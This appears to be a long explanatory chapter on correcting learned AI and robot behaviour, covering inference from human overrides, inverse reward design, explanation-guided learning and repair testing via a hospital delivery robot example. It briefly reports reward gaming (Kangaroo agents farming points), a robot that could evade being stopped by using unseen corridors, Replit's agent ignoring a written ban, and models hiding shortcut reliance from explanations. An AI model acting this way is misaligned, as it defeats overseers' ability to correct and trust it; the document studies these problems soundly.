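The sum runs over all the routes she could have picked, k stands for her weights, and β measures how reliably she follows them. When β is very large, the formula reduces to the inequalities. When β is zero, she chooses at random, so her choices carry no information about her weights. The learner then applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each set of weights by the chance that someone with those weights would have made the observed choice, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

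Suppose each of the four pairs starts with a probability of 25% and β is 1. The operator first chooses B over A and C, and later chooses E over D.

| Weights | Chance of choosing B | Probability after B | Probability after B and E |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0.5) | 27% | 11% | 4% |
| (10, 0.5) | 61% | 26% | 36% |
| (5, 1) | 61% | 26% | 9% |
| (10, 2) | 88% | 37% | 51% |

After the first choice, (10, 0.5) and (5, 1) are still equally likely. After the second, (10, 0.5) is four times as likely as (5, 1). The robot's old weights are now improbable but still possible, so later evidence could make them likely again.

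Jeon and colleagues apply the same formula to less obvious signals. Switching a robot off is a choice between the robot stopping where it is and carrying on. The learner can infer that the person preferred it to stop, but not what she would have liked it to do instead. A push is a choice among all the pushes she could have given. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) treat a push as evidence about the person's objective. They observe that robots have usually treated it as a disturbance and gone back to their old behaviour as soon as the person lets go.

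Some learners of this kind skip the full calculation and take a small step towards the correction, changing each weight in proportion to how much the correction changed that objective. When the operator replaces A with B, collisions fall by 0.3 and rooms by 3, so the room weight would rise ten times as much as the collision weight. That ratio comes from the units rather than from her choice, and counting collisions per hundred trips would reverse it. Ngui and colleagues mention earlier work that reduced unintended learning by updating only the objective that changed most, but that rule also depends on the units.

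Trips without an override are also evidence, though often weak. *MILE* (2025) models a person's decision to intervene as depending on what she expects the robot to do, how bad that would be, and how much trouble it is to intervene. With weights of (10, 0.5), B is half a point better than A for the operator. If reaching for the controls bothers her as much as losing a minute, she will let the robot continue with A, and a learner that treats this as agreement will keep the wrong weights.

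The moment of a takeover can also be misleading. *Q-OIL* (2026) analysed real interventions and found that people tended to step in after progress had stalled or reversed, not in response to one bad action. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026), the timing of a correction helped a robot guess the person's goal early on but added little about how she wanted the task done. An operator who takes over outside the ward may be objecting to a decision the robot made at the lift.

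### Weights as evidence of what the designer meant

The weights a designer writes down can be treated the same way. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that stated weights show only what behaviour the designer wanted in the situations she had in mind. Any other weights that would have produced the same behaviour in those situations are just as likely to be what she meant.

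"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a robot whose designer expects only grass and dirt, and so sets no penalty for lava. A robot that takes her reward weights literally drives through lava if that is the shortest way. One that uses inverse reward design works out that a heavy penalty for lava would have made no difference in training, so the missing penalty is not evidence that lava is safe. It then plans cautiously, choosing the path that does best under the worst of the plausible weights.

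If the delivery robot treats only (10, 0.5) and (5, 1) as plausible, the highest possible cost is 16 for D and 15 for E, so it would take E until someone gives it more information.

In simulated grid worlds, this kind of robot avoided the lava, even when it had no lava detector and relied on raw sensor readings. It did worse when a classifier trained only on familiar kinds of terrain processed the readings first. But its caution also makes it avoid unfamiliar things that are good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that such a robot will need to ask its designer follow-up questions.

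### When the true objective is missing

All these methods choose from a list of weights, which may not cover the operator's real concern. Suppose a stretcher approaches along route A, and she steers the robot into an adjoining room for two minutes. By the robot's objectives, this adds two minutes and one room, for a penalty of 2 + k_p, and has no benefit. With β at 1, the probability of her choice is between 2% and 8% under the four pairs of weights.

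Bayes' rule still produces an answer. If the four pairs start out equally likely, the probability that k_p is 0.5 rises from 50% to 70%, because her action is least improbable under the lowest room weight. The robot would learn that patients' rooms matter less, even though her correction was about stretchers.

The warning sign is that no candidate explains her choice well. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) describes a way for the robot to check for this. The usual methods estimate which hypothesis is most likely to be right. This one also estimates how well any of them explains the human's input, and the robot learns less when none explains it well. In the stretcher example, a β of zero gives her choice a probability of 50%, which is higher than any of the four pairs gives it at a β of 1. With β at zero,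 the update leaves the weights unchanged.

One odd correction may be a slip, but several of the same kind suggest that an objective is missing and someone has to add it. Ngui and colleagues describe an existing method in which a person teaches a robot a new objective by moving the robot from places where a problem is severe to places where the problem is absent. The engineer would learn what to teach from the stretcher note in the operator's log.

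### Copying, penalising or inferring

Most current robot learning doesn't infer weights at all. Engineers can train on the operator's action directly, or treat the takeover as a punishment.

| Use of the override | What the robot learns when B replaces A | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the action | In situations like this, take B | It has no reason to carry over to D and E |
| Penalise the takeover | Whatever came before it was bad | The blame may fall on the wrong step |
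| Infer the weights | 0.3k_c + 3k_p exceeds 4 | It fails if the list of objectives or the forecasts are wrong |

Copying is the best-developed approach. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey, traces it to a method called DAgger. A supervisor takes over at a difficult moment, the system records her actions, and the engineers add them to the training data. This concentrates the data on situations the robot handles badly. It also takes less of people's time than recording whole tasks, as *Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning* (2026) found on real robots.

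In *I3L* (2026), robots that move their whole bodies practised eight tasks, such as preparing breakfast, over four rounds of correction and retraining. People had to intervene less in every round, and the final policies succeeded on their own at least 90% of the time on every task. The remaining interventions clustered at particular steps. In the breakfast task, people soon rarely had to help the robot open the drawer, but they still had to help it with a second, smaller piece of bread.

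In *RaC* (2025), operators return the robot to a familiar position before showing it the right action, then end the attempt after the intervention. If the attempt continued, the later data would come from situations that the person created and the robot might not reach by itself.

*OHP-RL* (2026) points out that a robot that only imitates corrections is limited by their quality and by which situations they cover. Operators' corrections can be clumsy, especially on complicated machines, so *ROVE* (2026) treats takeovers of humanoid robots as data of mixed quality instead of expert examples.

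One way past the ceiling is to combine corrections with trial and error. *UniIntervene* (2026) tested its method on five tasks with a real robot arm, against HIL-SERL, an established system that also learns from both. Average success was 8.6% higher, and the share of the robot's steps under human control was 57% lower. The tasks involved skills such as handling objects, where the robot either succeeds or fails, so the results don't show whether a robot has learned how many minutes to give up to avoid a collision.

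Penalties can use the fact that a person stepped in, even if that person's own action was poor. *Res-HIL* (2026) subtracts reward from the last few steps before a takeover, with the largest penalty on the final step. It penalises only the first few takeovers in an attempt, so that the penalties don't outweigh the reward for finishing the task. The pattern in *Q-OIL* is a problem for this scheme, because if people step in after a long stall, the steps just before the takeover may not be the ones that caused the stall.

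*How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) argues against including takeovers in the reward at all. Agents calculate the value of each step from the steps that follow, so a penalty at one step spreads to earlier steps and changes the balance of objectives everywhere. The paper instead proposes predicting separately how likely a takeover is. This prediction influences which action the agent chooses without changing the task's reward, and engineers can switch it off without affecting the rest.

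The separation also helps the operator, because a penalty for takeovers rewards the robot for not being stopped. The robot could avoid being stopped by driving well, or by using corridors she can't see.

### Letting people reset the weights

The hospital could avoid much of this guesswork by letting people set the weights directly. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) argues that agents should keep their objectives separate instead of learning from one merged reward. Such an agent prepares good policies for many trade-offs in advance, and a person or a rule selects one when the agent is in use. If the hospital decides that a collision should count as ten minutes, the robot can take route B on its next trip without retraining.

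In the proposed cycle of review and adjustment, the repair depends on the fault. If the outcome was unwelcome but the forecasts were right, the overseer selects a different trade-off. If a forecast was wrong, the agent needs more training. If the review reveals an objective that nobody had listed, the engineers have to change the system itself.

Keeping the objectives separate also allows choices that no weighted sum can produce. For example, a route F might take 13 minutes, with 0.2 expected collisions and two patients' rooms, making it faster than B and safer than A. Under a weighted sum, F beats A only if 0.1k_c + k_p is above 1.5, and beats B only if the same quantity is below 1, so no weights make it the best. A hospital that wants the fastest route with at most two rooms would still choose F. Some strict orders of priority, such as safety first and speed only to break ties, can't be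 written as a single number.

Vamplew and colleagues make a theoretical case and report no trials. Their scheme requires someone with the judgment and authority to set the weights, which an operator in a hurry may lack. She might set k_c to 10 after seeing one accident, just as she might override the system for that reason. Any weight she sets also reflects the trips she had in mind, so the argument of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applies to it too.

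### Values without a common scale

Everything so far assumes that right weights exist, even if nobody has found them. Wang (2026), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that for some decisions they don't, because the options are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Suppose the quick route runs through a room where a family is saying goodbye to a dying relative, and the long one delays another patient's painkiller. A nurse may have no preference. We can test whether she finds the routes equal by making the quick one thirty seconds quicker. If she found them equal, this small improvement would make her prefer the quick route, so if she still has no preference, they are incommensurable.

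A weighted sum can't represent her answer, because one route's total must be lower than the other's or equal to it. Listing the routes that are not worse on every count doesn't help, since the list also includes pairs that anyone could easily choose between. An agent that learns from her overrides will go wrong if she has to pick a route and arbitrarily picks the long one, because it will record a preference she doesn't have. With a low β, the agent would allow for some randomness in her choice, but it would still treat the choice as noisy evidence of true weights.

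Wang suggests giving the agent several acceptable sets of weights and letting it decide only when they all lead to the same choice. With (10, 0.5) and (5, 1), the robot would take B on the first trip. On the second, the two sets rank D and E differently, and still do if D becomes half a minute faster, so the robot would report a hard choice. A robot that was merely unsure of the operator's weights could make the same calculation, but asking more questions should then narrow the range of weights, whereas the range will remain if the values are incommensurable. Wang has not tested the idea. Some philosophers also hold that hard choices only reflect missing knowledge, in which case better information would settle them.

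One reply to the objection is that a system can use fixed limits where it matters most and weights for the rest. A limit such as "never enter a room where a patient is dying" doesn't require the system to weigh one goal against another. But limits can conflict. If the system must also always clear the corridor for a stretcher, and can only do so by going through that room, the limits don't determine which one should give way.

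Another reply is to refer hard choices to a person. Vamplew and colleagues want an agent to do this, or shut down safely, when it is too uncertain about the trade-off people would want. Wang objects that this is impractical when decisions are frequent or fast, as they are for a self-driving car. The objection has less force for the hospital's delivery robot, which can usually wait at the lift for an answer. When there is no time to ask, Vamplew and colleagues would have the agent act and report the case for review. The reviewers may then set a policy without claiming that one option was better.

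### Corrections that language-model agents keep as text

The language model that dispatches the hospital's robots has no k_c to adjust. Its developers could retrain it, but the operator's easier option is to write the correction down for the model to read next time. She can store it in several forms:

- A rule: "Don't send robots through patients' rooms at lunchtime."
- A preference: "This ward would rather wait four minutes than have a robot pass through."
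- A memory of the case: "On Tuesday at noon the operator changed A to B because of the rooms. C was also open."

The rule is the easiest to apply but loses the most information. It leaves out how much delay the ward would accept, and it doesn't mention collisions, so it can't guide the dispatcher on the trip with D and E. The preference contains an exchange rate. The memory keeps the options she rejected, and someone calculating the inequalities above would need those, but to use the memory the model has to recognise when a new case is similar.

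Rules also conflict. If the dispatcher has one note to keep out of patients' rooms and another to deliver painkillers promptly, neither covers what to do when it can't do both. Wang points out that training a model on a written constitution doesn't remove this problem, because training still uses a weighted reward to make trade-offs between principles. The resulting weights are implicit and don't appear in the text.

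Evidence that written corrections change an agent's behavior is indirect and mixed. Replit's coding agent ignored a written ban, the shop agent Canale and Soulis studied could read the relevant policy and still make its mistake, and the prompt Gema and colleagues tried helped fewer than half of their models. These cases concern whether agents follow a text they have just read. Carrying a correction over to a new case is harder, because the agent must also judge whether the correction applies.

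A robotics result suggests how to write corrections that carry over properly to new situations. Ngui and colleagues wanted a robot to avoid a laptop only while it was carrying an open cup. They gave it corrections with an open cup and an equal number of examples with a closed cup, in which no path was better than another. Two of their models then learned to ignore the laptop almost perfectly when the cup was closed. A written rule can include the same kind of contrast, such as "Avoid patients' rooms at lunchtime, but at night route A is fine." If the operator's reason was the lunchtime trolleys, the operator should name them in the note, because a dispatcher that reads only about rooms will still choose D.

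## Correcting the evidence an agent relies on

Correcting the delivery robot's route or weights does not change its prediction that a corridor is empty whenever the lights are low. Suppose the robot has made 1,000 trips in dim light, 980 at night through empty corridors and 20 during the afternoon rest hour, when visitors were walking about. The rule "dim means empty" is right 98% of the time. The operator corrects the other 20 trips and the engineer retrains the network. The network can now fit all 1,000 trips by learning that dim corridors are empty except in the early afternoon. If it does, the robot will again predict an empty corridor when a ward lowers its lights for a film on a Saturday morning.

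A model can learn a misleading pattern even when its training labels are correct. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) describes a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would have to return to hospital, so that doctors could decide whom to treat first. It learned that asthma lowers the risk, although pneumonia is more dangerous for people with asthma. The patients with asthma had better results because they had received better care from the start. Checking the labels would not have exposed this problem.

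In explanation-guided learning, people correct the reasons a model gives as well as its answers. They mark evidence the model should not have used, and training then discourages the model from using it.

### A penalty for the wrong reasons

Ross and colleagues add a penalty to the quantity that a network minimises during training:

L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

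The first term is the prediction error. For each example n and possible answer k, yₙₖ is 1 if k is the right answer and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the network gives to k. The error is small when the network gives the right answer a high probability.

The second term is the penalty for wrong reasons. In it, xₙⱼ is one input of example n, such as the brightness of a pixel, and Aₙⱼ is 1 if a person has marked that input as irrelevant and 0 if not. The derivative measures how much the network's output would change if the input changed slightly. Squaring it makes increases and decreases count alike. The last term keeps the network's internal parameters θᵢ small, a common precaution in training. The coefficients λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties.

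Suppose the robot's network has one input, darkness, and two possible answers, "empty" and "busy". It calculates a score z and gives "empty" the probability p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). The derivative of log p + log(1 − p) with respect to z is 1 − 2p, which is −0.8 when p is 0.9. If z rises by 2 for each unit of darkness, the derivative with respect to darkness is −1.6. Squaring this and multiplying by λ₁ gives a penalty of 2.56λ₁. The penalty would be zero if z did not depend on darkness.

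Engineers usually choose a number like λ₁ by trying several values and keeping the one with the best accuracy on held-out data. That fails here because the held-out data normally contain the same shortcut, so a network that uses it scores well. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty is about as large as the prediction error. In the example, the error is −log 0.9, or about 0.105, so λ₁ would be about 0.04. Being wrong by a factor of ten made little difference in their tests, but with a much larger λ₁ the network did no better than guessing.

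The researchers tested the method on pictures of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square identified the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. An ordinary network scored 99.6% in training and 55% in the test. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same network reaches on digits without squares.

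Another test shows why labels alone could not have done this. The researchers made small coloured images that followed both of two rules or neither. One rule was that the four corners had the same colour, and the other was that the three pixels at the top middle had different colours. The labels fit both rules equally well, and the network learned the corner rule every time. When the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant, it learned the other rule. This took about 1,000 marked images, or 5% of the data, but 50 were enough when every training batch included some of them.

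These corrections all require someone to know which cue is wrong. When nobody does, Ross and colleagues train a network, mark the inputs it was most sensitive to, and train another network that has to avoid them. After a few rounds, an expert can compare several accurate networks that work for different reasons and pick the one whose reasons make sense. On the digits, one round recovered normal accuracy without anyone marking the squares, though the network from a later round partly went back to using the squares.

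The method works better for a grey square in a corner than for dim light. Lighting affects the robot's entire camera image, so an engineer who marks every pixel it affects also marks the pixels that show the visitors.

### Correcting with altered examples

In *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, Teso and Kersting (2018) correct the training data instead of adding a penalty. Their method, CAIPI, is a loop between a model and a user.

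1. The model trains on the examples that already have answers.
2. It selects a new example, typically one it is unsure about.
3. It shows the user its prediction and the parts of the example that mattered most. A separate program called LIME finds these parts by altering the example many times and fitting a simple model to the changes in the prediction.
4. If the prediction is wrong, the user gives the right answer. If it is right but rests on the wrong parts, the user marks those parts. If both are right, the user does nothing.
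5. For each marked part, the program makes copies of the example in which only that part differs. It can fill the part with random values, for instance, or with the values from another example that has the same answer. The copies keep the original answer.
6. The model retrains with the copies included, and the loop starts again.

On a night run, the robot's network might correctly predict an empty corridor because of the ceiling lights. The engineer marks the lights, and the program adds copies of the image with brighter lighting, all labeled "empty". Training on these copies teaches the network that bright corridors can be empty. To teach it that dim corridors can be busy, she also needs to mark the lights in a daytime image of a crowd.

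Both corrections come from trips on which nothing went wrong. CAIPI collects only the right answer for the failed prediction in the rest hour. An engineer who reviews only the failures would therefore miss the examples most useful for removing the shortcut.

Teso and Kersting tested the altered copies on pictures of clothing with a patch in one corner that gave away the label. Without corrections, a network scored 48% once the patches became random. Adding one altered copy of each training picture raised the score to 82%, and adding several raised it above the 85% achieved with Ross and colleagues' penalty. But the researchers assumed perfect corrections for every training picture instead of having people mark them, and there were far more pictures than a user could check.

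The effect of the corrections also depends on the type of model. On the coloured images with two rules, the copies had little effect on a classifier that spreads its reliance over many inputs, but a similar classifier that tends to rely on few inputs moved clearly towards whichever rule the corrections supported.

In a small questionnaire, 17 students watched three learning sessions with identical predictions. When they saw no explanations, 35% believed that the model had learned the right rule. This rose to 65% when the explanations eventually highlighted the right pixels, and fell to 12% when they never did. The scenario was made up, so the questionnaire measures how much people rely on explanations but can't show whether they should.

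### The opponent's paddle in Pong

A penalty or an altered copy helps only after someone notices the shortcut, and researchers had overlooked one for years in the video game Pong, where the player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball past an opponent. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found the shortcut by using an agent whose decisions pass through concepts that people can name.

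1. A program lists the objects on the screen with their properties, such as position, size and colour.
2. Fixed formulas calculate relations between the objects, such as distance and speed.
3. A small network learns by trial and error to choose actions from these properties and relations.
4. The researchers convert the network into a decision tree, which a person can follow from test to test.

In Pong, the tree chose its moves from the vertical distance between the agent's paddle and the opponent's, and largely ignored the ball. This worked because the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a slight delay. Their vertical positions have a correlation above 99%. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may be the more reliable signal.

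Ordinary agents, which learn directly from the screen, had shown no sign of this. Their importance maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which a sensible player would also watch. Such a map shows that an object matters but not how the agent uses it, so it looks the same whether the agent follows the ball or the opponent.

Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible. It still played, and the ball moved as before, but both the ordinary agents and the one with named concepts did no better than random play. Part of the ordinary agents' drop may have come from the unfamiliar screen, since they had never seen Pong without an opponent. The researchers therefore also used a version in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball. For the agent with named concepts, the reason for the drop could already be seen in the tree.

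The repair was to remove the opponent from the list of objects and train the agent on what remained. The new agent could play whether the opponent was visible or hidden. It learned to return the ball with steep vertical shots that are hard for the opponent to reach.

An operator who judged the original agent by its score would have found nothing to correct, because the shortcut never fails in the normal game. The shortcut matters only if the opponent's behaviour can change. Similarly, the delivery robot's reliance on dim light was harmless until a ward introduced a rest hour.

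Named concepts also make it easier to correct a reward. In the game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her young. But punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points in total, so agents stayed there and punched. They reached high scores without finishing the level. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward of this form:

R = Σ α_g g

Each g is a named quantity, such as a distance, and α_g sets how much the agent gains or loses for each unit of it. The agent finished the level when its reward was based on the distance between mother and young. The fault was in the reward, not in the evidence the agent used, but the researchers could express the correction with the same list of concepts. For the delivery robot, an engineer could add the missing term to the cost sum by defining the distance to the nearest stretcher and giving it a weight.

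Agents that used named concepts did about as well as ordinary agents or better on all nine games tested. However, the researchers took the object positions from the game's memory, so the positions were almost perfect. When they simulated a worse detector, which missed 5% of objects and misplaced the rest by a few pixels, network versions of the agents still learned to play comparably well in every game except Kangaroo. The researchers also simulated the human guidance by deciding themselves what to remove and what to reward. They knew the games well, and it is unclear how often an operator would have spotted the paddle in a decision tree.

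### Whether the behaviour changes or only the explanation

Ross and colleagues say that their penalty relies on the assumption that correcting a faithful explanation of a model should also correct the model. But training only has to make the penalty small, and a network can do that while still using the shortcut.

Suppose the lights in the robot's training images are always either fully on or at night level. The network could learn a score that is flat around each level and changes sharply halfway between them. A small change in brightness would then leave the score of every training image unchanged, so both the derivative and the penalty would be zero. A heat map based on derivatives would make the lighting look irrelevant, yet switching the lights from fully on to night level would change the prediction from "busy" to "empty".

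Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested how far explanation-guided learning changes what models do. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and planted one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background that went with each garment, or a tint over the whole picture. The shortcut matched the right answer in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training pictures. In the main test, the shortcut was random. They compared four methods, each using the garment's outline as the correct reason.

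| Method | What it does in training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Shows the model the garment alone | Clearest gains in accuracy, modest change in explanations |
| Uncertainty | Discourages confident answers when the garment is missing | Rarely helped |
| Invariance | Penalises sensitivity to anything outside the garment | Small, uneven gains in accuracy, much better-looking explanations |
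| Alignment | Makes the heat map match the outline of the garment | Much the same as invariance |

The first two methods use data augmentation, which changes the training pictures, and the other two act on the explanation. Augmentation raised average accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points. The methods that act on the explanation raised it by at most 1.6 points, but they increased the share of the heat map that fell on the garment by up to 14 points. That made the explanations more plausible, meaning that they agreed better with what a person would mark.

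The researchers also showed the models either the garment without the shortcut or the shortcut without the garment, and subtracted one accuracy from the other:

Φ = accuracy on the garment alone − accuracy on the shortcut alone

A model that scores 40% on garments and 80% on shortcuts has a Φ of −40 points, so it relies mainly on the shortcut. Of the four methods, sufficiency raised Φ most reliably. It worked best for the corner square and for strong background shortcuts, because isolating the garment removes both. It helped much less with the tint, which also covers the garment.

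The robot's dim light resembles the tint, so cutting people out of the camera images would not remove it. The hospital would do better to record the same corridors, busy and empty, in both bright and dim light.

In one case, combining all four methods improved accuracy in the main test and shifted both the model's reliance and its heat maps towards the garment. But the heat maps scored lower than before on a separate test of whether they matched the model's behaviour. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that training had shifted the heat maps further than the model's reliance. The remaining reliance on the shortcut was then harder to see in the heat maps than before the correction.

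The same training also used a heat map based on derivatives, and the clearest improvements were in explanations of that family. Explanations that alter larger parts of the picture improved less. This would be expected if the models had partly adjusted to the measurement, so an engineer should check a repair with a different kind of explanation from the one used in training.

These gains are probably larger than an engineer would get in practice. The researchers chose the strength of each method by its accuracy in the main test, where the shortcut was random, and an engineer who doesn't know about the shortcut would not have such a test. The training helped little or not at all where the shortcut was weak or absent. Some models that improved in the main test also got worse on pictures where the shortcut still worked, as expected when a model relies on it less.

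Penalties gave modest results, whereas Ross and colleagues reported full recovery on the digits. They had marked the exact squares that caused the problem, and they used simple images and a small network. Dembinsky and colleagues marked everything except the garment, and they caution that an outline drawn by a person may not be the evidence a network should use. They accept that constraining explanations can work where the marks have a firmer basis, such as a physical calculation of where a crack puts stress on a material.

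### How well people correct explanations

Most tests of these methods assume that the person's marks are correct. Real users may mark the wrong thing, and their judgement could depend on what they have just seen. Earlier research found that people who saw a system succeed at first later relied on it too much, while people who saw early errors underestimated it. However, people in that research chose what to inspect and could not correct the system.

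*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the order in which people see a system's correct and incorrect outputs affects how they correct it. Participants saw 40 blurred photographs, each with a box that supposedly showed where a classifier had found a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it to the right place. The classifier did not exist, so the researchers could control when the boxes were wrong. In the first experiment, 359 people saw boxes that were right 60% of the time overall. Halfway through, the share of correct boxes rose from 40% to 80% for some participants and fell from 80% to 40% for others. For the rest, it stayed at 60%.

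The order hardly affected the quality of the corrections. On average, participants' boxes covered 76%, 75% and 76% of the face in the three groups. The only clear order effect was that people who had seen most of the errors early agreed slightly less with misplaced boxes on difficult photographs, with an overlap of 0.19 compared with 0.24 in the other two groups.

In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions and believed that the classifier had been updated in between. The first session differed between groups, but the second was the same for everyone. The classifier's performance before the supposed update did not significantly affect how much people agreed with it afterwards. Any effects on the quality of their corrections were again small and inconsistent.

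The difficulty of the photographs mattered much more than their order. In the first experiment, participants covered 88% of the face in easy photographs and 62% in difficult ones. A hospital that collects corrections would therefore gain more from clear images and extra time than from shuffling the cases. The task was also much easier than most, since everybody knows what a face is. Few people could say as quickly which parts of a corridor should influence a robot's forecast. The experiments had no classifier, so they can't show what a model would have learned from the corrections.

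Marking parts of an image lets people correct only some kinds of reasons. In *Interactive Program Generation for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations*, Kim, He and colleagues (2025) let people correct a system in the same form as its explanations. Twenty experienced football players without a programming background wore mixed-reality headsets and taught the system a tactic, such as luring a defender away from a teammate, by acting out the move and talking through their reasons. A model that handles both language and images then wrote a program for the tactic.

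The system explained what it had learned with a chart of its decisions and a figure that acted out the tactic and described its reasons aloud. Players could point to a step in the chart or a place on the pitch, say what was wrong, and have the model rewrite the program. Sixteen of the 20 players gave only one round of feedback because time was short.

The researchers measured completeness by asking each player to draw the correct decision chart and counting how much of it appeared in the system's own:

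completeness = (matching steps + matching links) / (all steps and links in the player's chart) × 100

Completeness rose by a statistically significant average of 16.68% across 12 of the players. Correctness, which the players scored by watching the figure perform, rose by 6.87% across 18 players, but this could have been chance (p = 0.10). The players judged both versions of their own program and knew which was which, and there was no comparison group.

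Seven players saw no improvement on either measure. In four of these cases the program got stuck waiting for a condition that never came true, and the explanation didn't show which condition. Two players wanted the figure to run in a curve, but the system had no command for that. In two cases, the model made the repair without the original demonstration and deleted steps the player wanted to keep. One player had ended her comments with "Okay, we can stop here", and the model cut the program short at that point.

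These failures show that, besides a readable explanation, a correction needs a system that can express the change and that keeps whatever the person didn't mention. The first attempts had also gone better when players gave their reasons. Nine of the ten players with the best initial programs had stated the purpose of their actions, and seven had described what to do if things turned out differently.

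### Editing the model directly

Retraining can be slow, and it may change behavior that was fine. If an explanation shows the quantities a model uses in its calculations, a person can change those quantities instead. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) lists the email program by Kulesza and colleagues as an example, since its users could adjust the weights of the words behind a prediction.

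In a model with named concepts, one part turns the input into concepts and another turns the concepts into a decision. If the robot's concept list has "corridor: empty" when the operator can see visitors, she can change the value to "busy", and the second part will recalculate the route. This corrects only that trip, because the first part will still label dimly lit corridors as empty.

Changing a decision tree is more lasting. Suppose the robot's tree first tests whether the light is below 30%. If it is, the robot takes route A. If not, the tree tests whether people are in view. The engineer can delete the first test so that the robot uses the second on every trip. But the robot learned the second test only from brightly lit corridors, where people are easy to see. The test may need a different threshold in the dark, so the edit can expose a new fault.

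Removing an input doesn't always remove the information it carried. When Delfosse and colleagues withheld calculated relations, such as the distances between objects, from their agents, the network versions played about as well as before in eight of the nine games. A network can work out a distance from two positions. The decision trees couldn't do this as easily, and they got worse in six games. If an engineer removes a robot's light sensor reading, a network may still recover the light level from shadows in the camera image. Pong was an easier case because the best substitute for the opponent's position was the ball's position, which the agent should have been using.

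A further option is to calculate which belief would have to change. Stein (2021), in *Generating High-Quality Explanations for Navigation in Partially-Revealed Environments*, does this for a simulated robot that looks for a destination in a building it has only partly seen. For each unexplored passage, a network estimates the chance P that it leads to the destination, the cost R_S of going on if it does, and the cost R_E of finding out that it doesn't. The planner combines them:

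Q = D + P R_S + (1 − P)(R_E + Q′)

D is the cost of reaching the passage and Q′ is the cost of the best remaining option. Suppose the delivery robot is in an unfamiliar wing and always needs another 15 minutes if a passage fails.

| Passage | D | P | R_S | R_E | Expected minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 2 | 0.8 | 8 | 5 | 2 + 6.4 + 0.2 × 20 = 12.4 |
| West | 3 | 0.6 | 6 | 5 | 3 + 3.6 + 0.4 × 20 = 14.6 |

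The robot goes east. If the operator asks why it didn't go west, a useful answer is that it would have gone west if it had thought the east passage was less than about 62% likely to lead to the ward. An operator who knows that builders have closed the east passage can then see which belief is wrong.

Stein's method finds such an answer by adjusting the network in small steps until it prefers the other passage. Only the few most important estimates can drive the adjustment, so the explanation is short but includes everything that drove the change. The same adjustment can then serve as the correction. In simulated buildings based on real floor plans, the trained agents' average costs were 9.1% lower than those of a planner without learning, and 12.7% lower after such corrections. Because the correction slightly retrains the network, it can also affect estimates for passages nobody asked about.

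A language model has no list of named concepts to edit, but an engineer can train a second network to split the model's internal activity into features, each of which responds to something a person may recognise, such as mentions of a deadline. Someone reads the passages that activate a feature and judges whether that feature should affect the decision. The engineer then sets the unwanted features to zero whenever the model runs.

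The aim might be to stop the ward manager's dislike of late deliveries from influencing the hospital's dispatcher. But a feature that responds to his impatience may also respond to a nurse's urgent request for a painkiller, and removing it would affect both. The information could also remain in other features, as it did in the game-playing networks.

Choosing the right features is also difficult. In tests by Zhong and colleagues and by Sheshadri and colleagues, several tools that read or steer a model's internal activity did not reliably help investigators find faults. This is only indirect evidence about repairs, but it suggests that an engineer should not trust a feature's label. She can test the edit by giving the dispatcher the same orders with and without the manager's email, before and after the edit, and checking whether its choice of route still depends on the email.

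## Checking the repaired system and its operators

Running the dispatcher with and without the manager's email tests only one edit against one influence. Before relying on a repaired agent, the hospital also needs to test it in situations where the fault could return or the repair could have done damage. It should check its operators too, because the quality of a repair depends on the overrides and marks they supplied.

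### An acceptance test

Suppose the engineer has retrained the delivery robot so that it no longer treats dim light as a sign of an empty corridor. She can test the repair on four sets of cases.

| Cases | For the robot | What a failure would mean |
|---|---|---|
| The original case | The rest-hour trip with visitors in the corridor | The robot has not learned the correction |
| Cases where the old cue misleads | Dim corridors with people in them at other hours, and bright ones that are empty | The robot still uses the light, perhaps together with the clock |
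| Cases that were right before | Night runs on route A | The repair has damaged something that worked |
| Cases kept back from training | Trips on a ward whose records the engineer never used | The robot has memorised the training trips |

A robot that has learned "dim means empty, except in the early afternoon" would pass tests on the original trip and the night runs. It would fail only when a ward dims its lights at some other hour. After a change to a weight, the misleading cases are trips where the old and new weights lead to different routes.

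The engineer should write down the right decision for each case beforehand, then count wrong decisions rather than accidents. Even route B has 0.1 expected collisions per trip, so 150 correctly chosen trips on it would still result in about 15 collisions.

If she finds no wrong decisions, the fault rate may still be above zero. With a true rate of p, the chance of seeing no faults in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly

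p = 3 / n

By the rule of three, 150 faultless trials show with 95% confidence that the rate of wrong decisions is below about 2%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 such trials. One wrong decision in the 150 raises the limit to about 3.2%.

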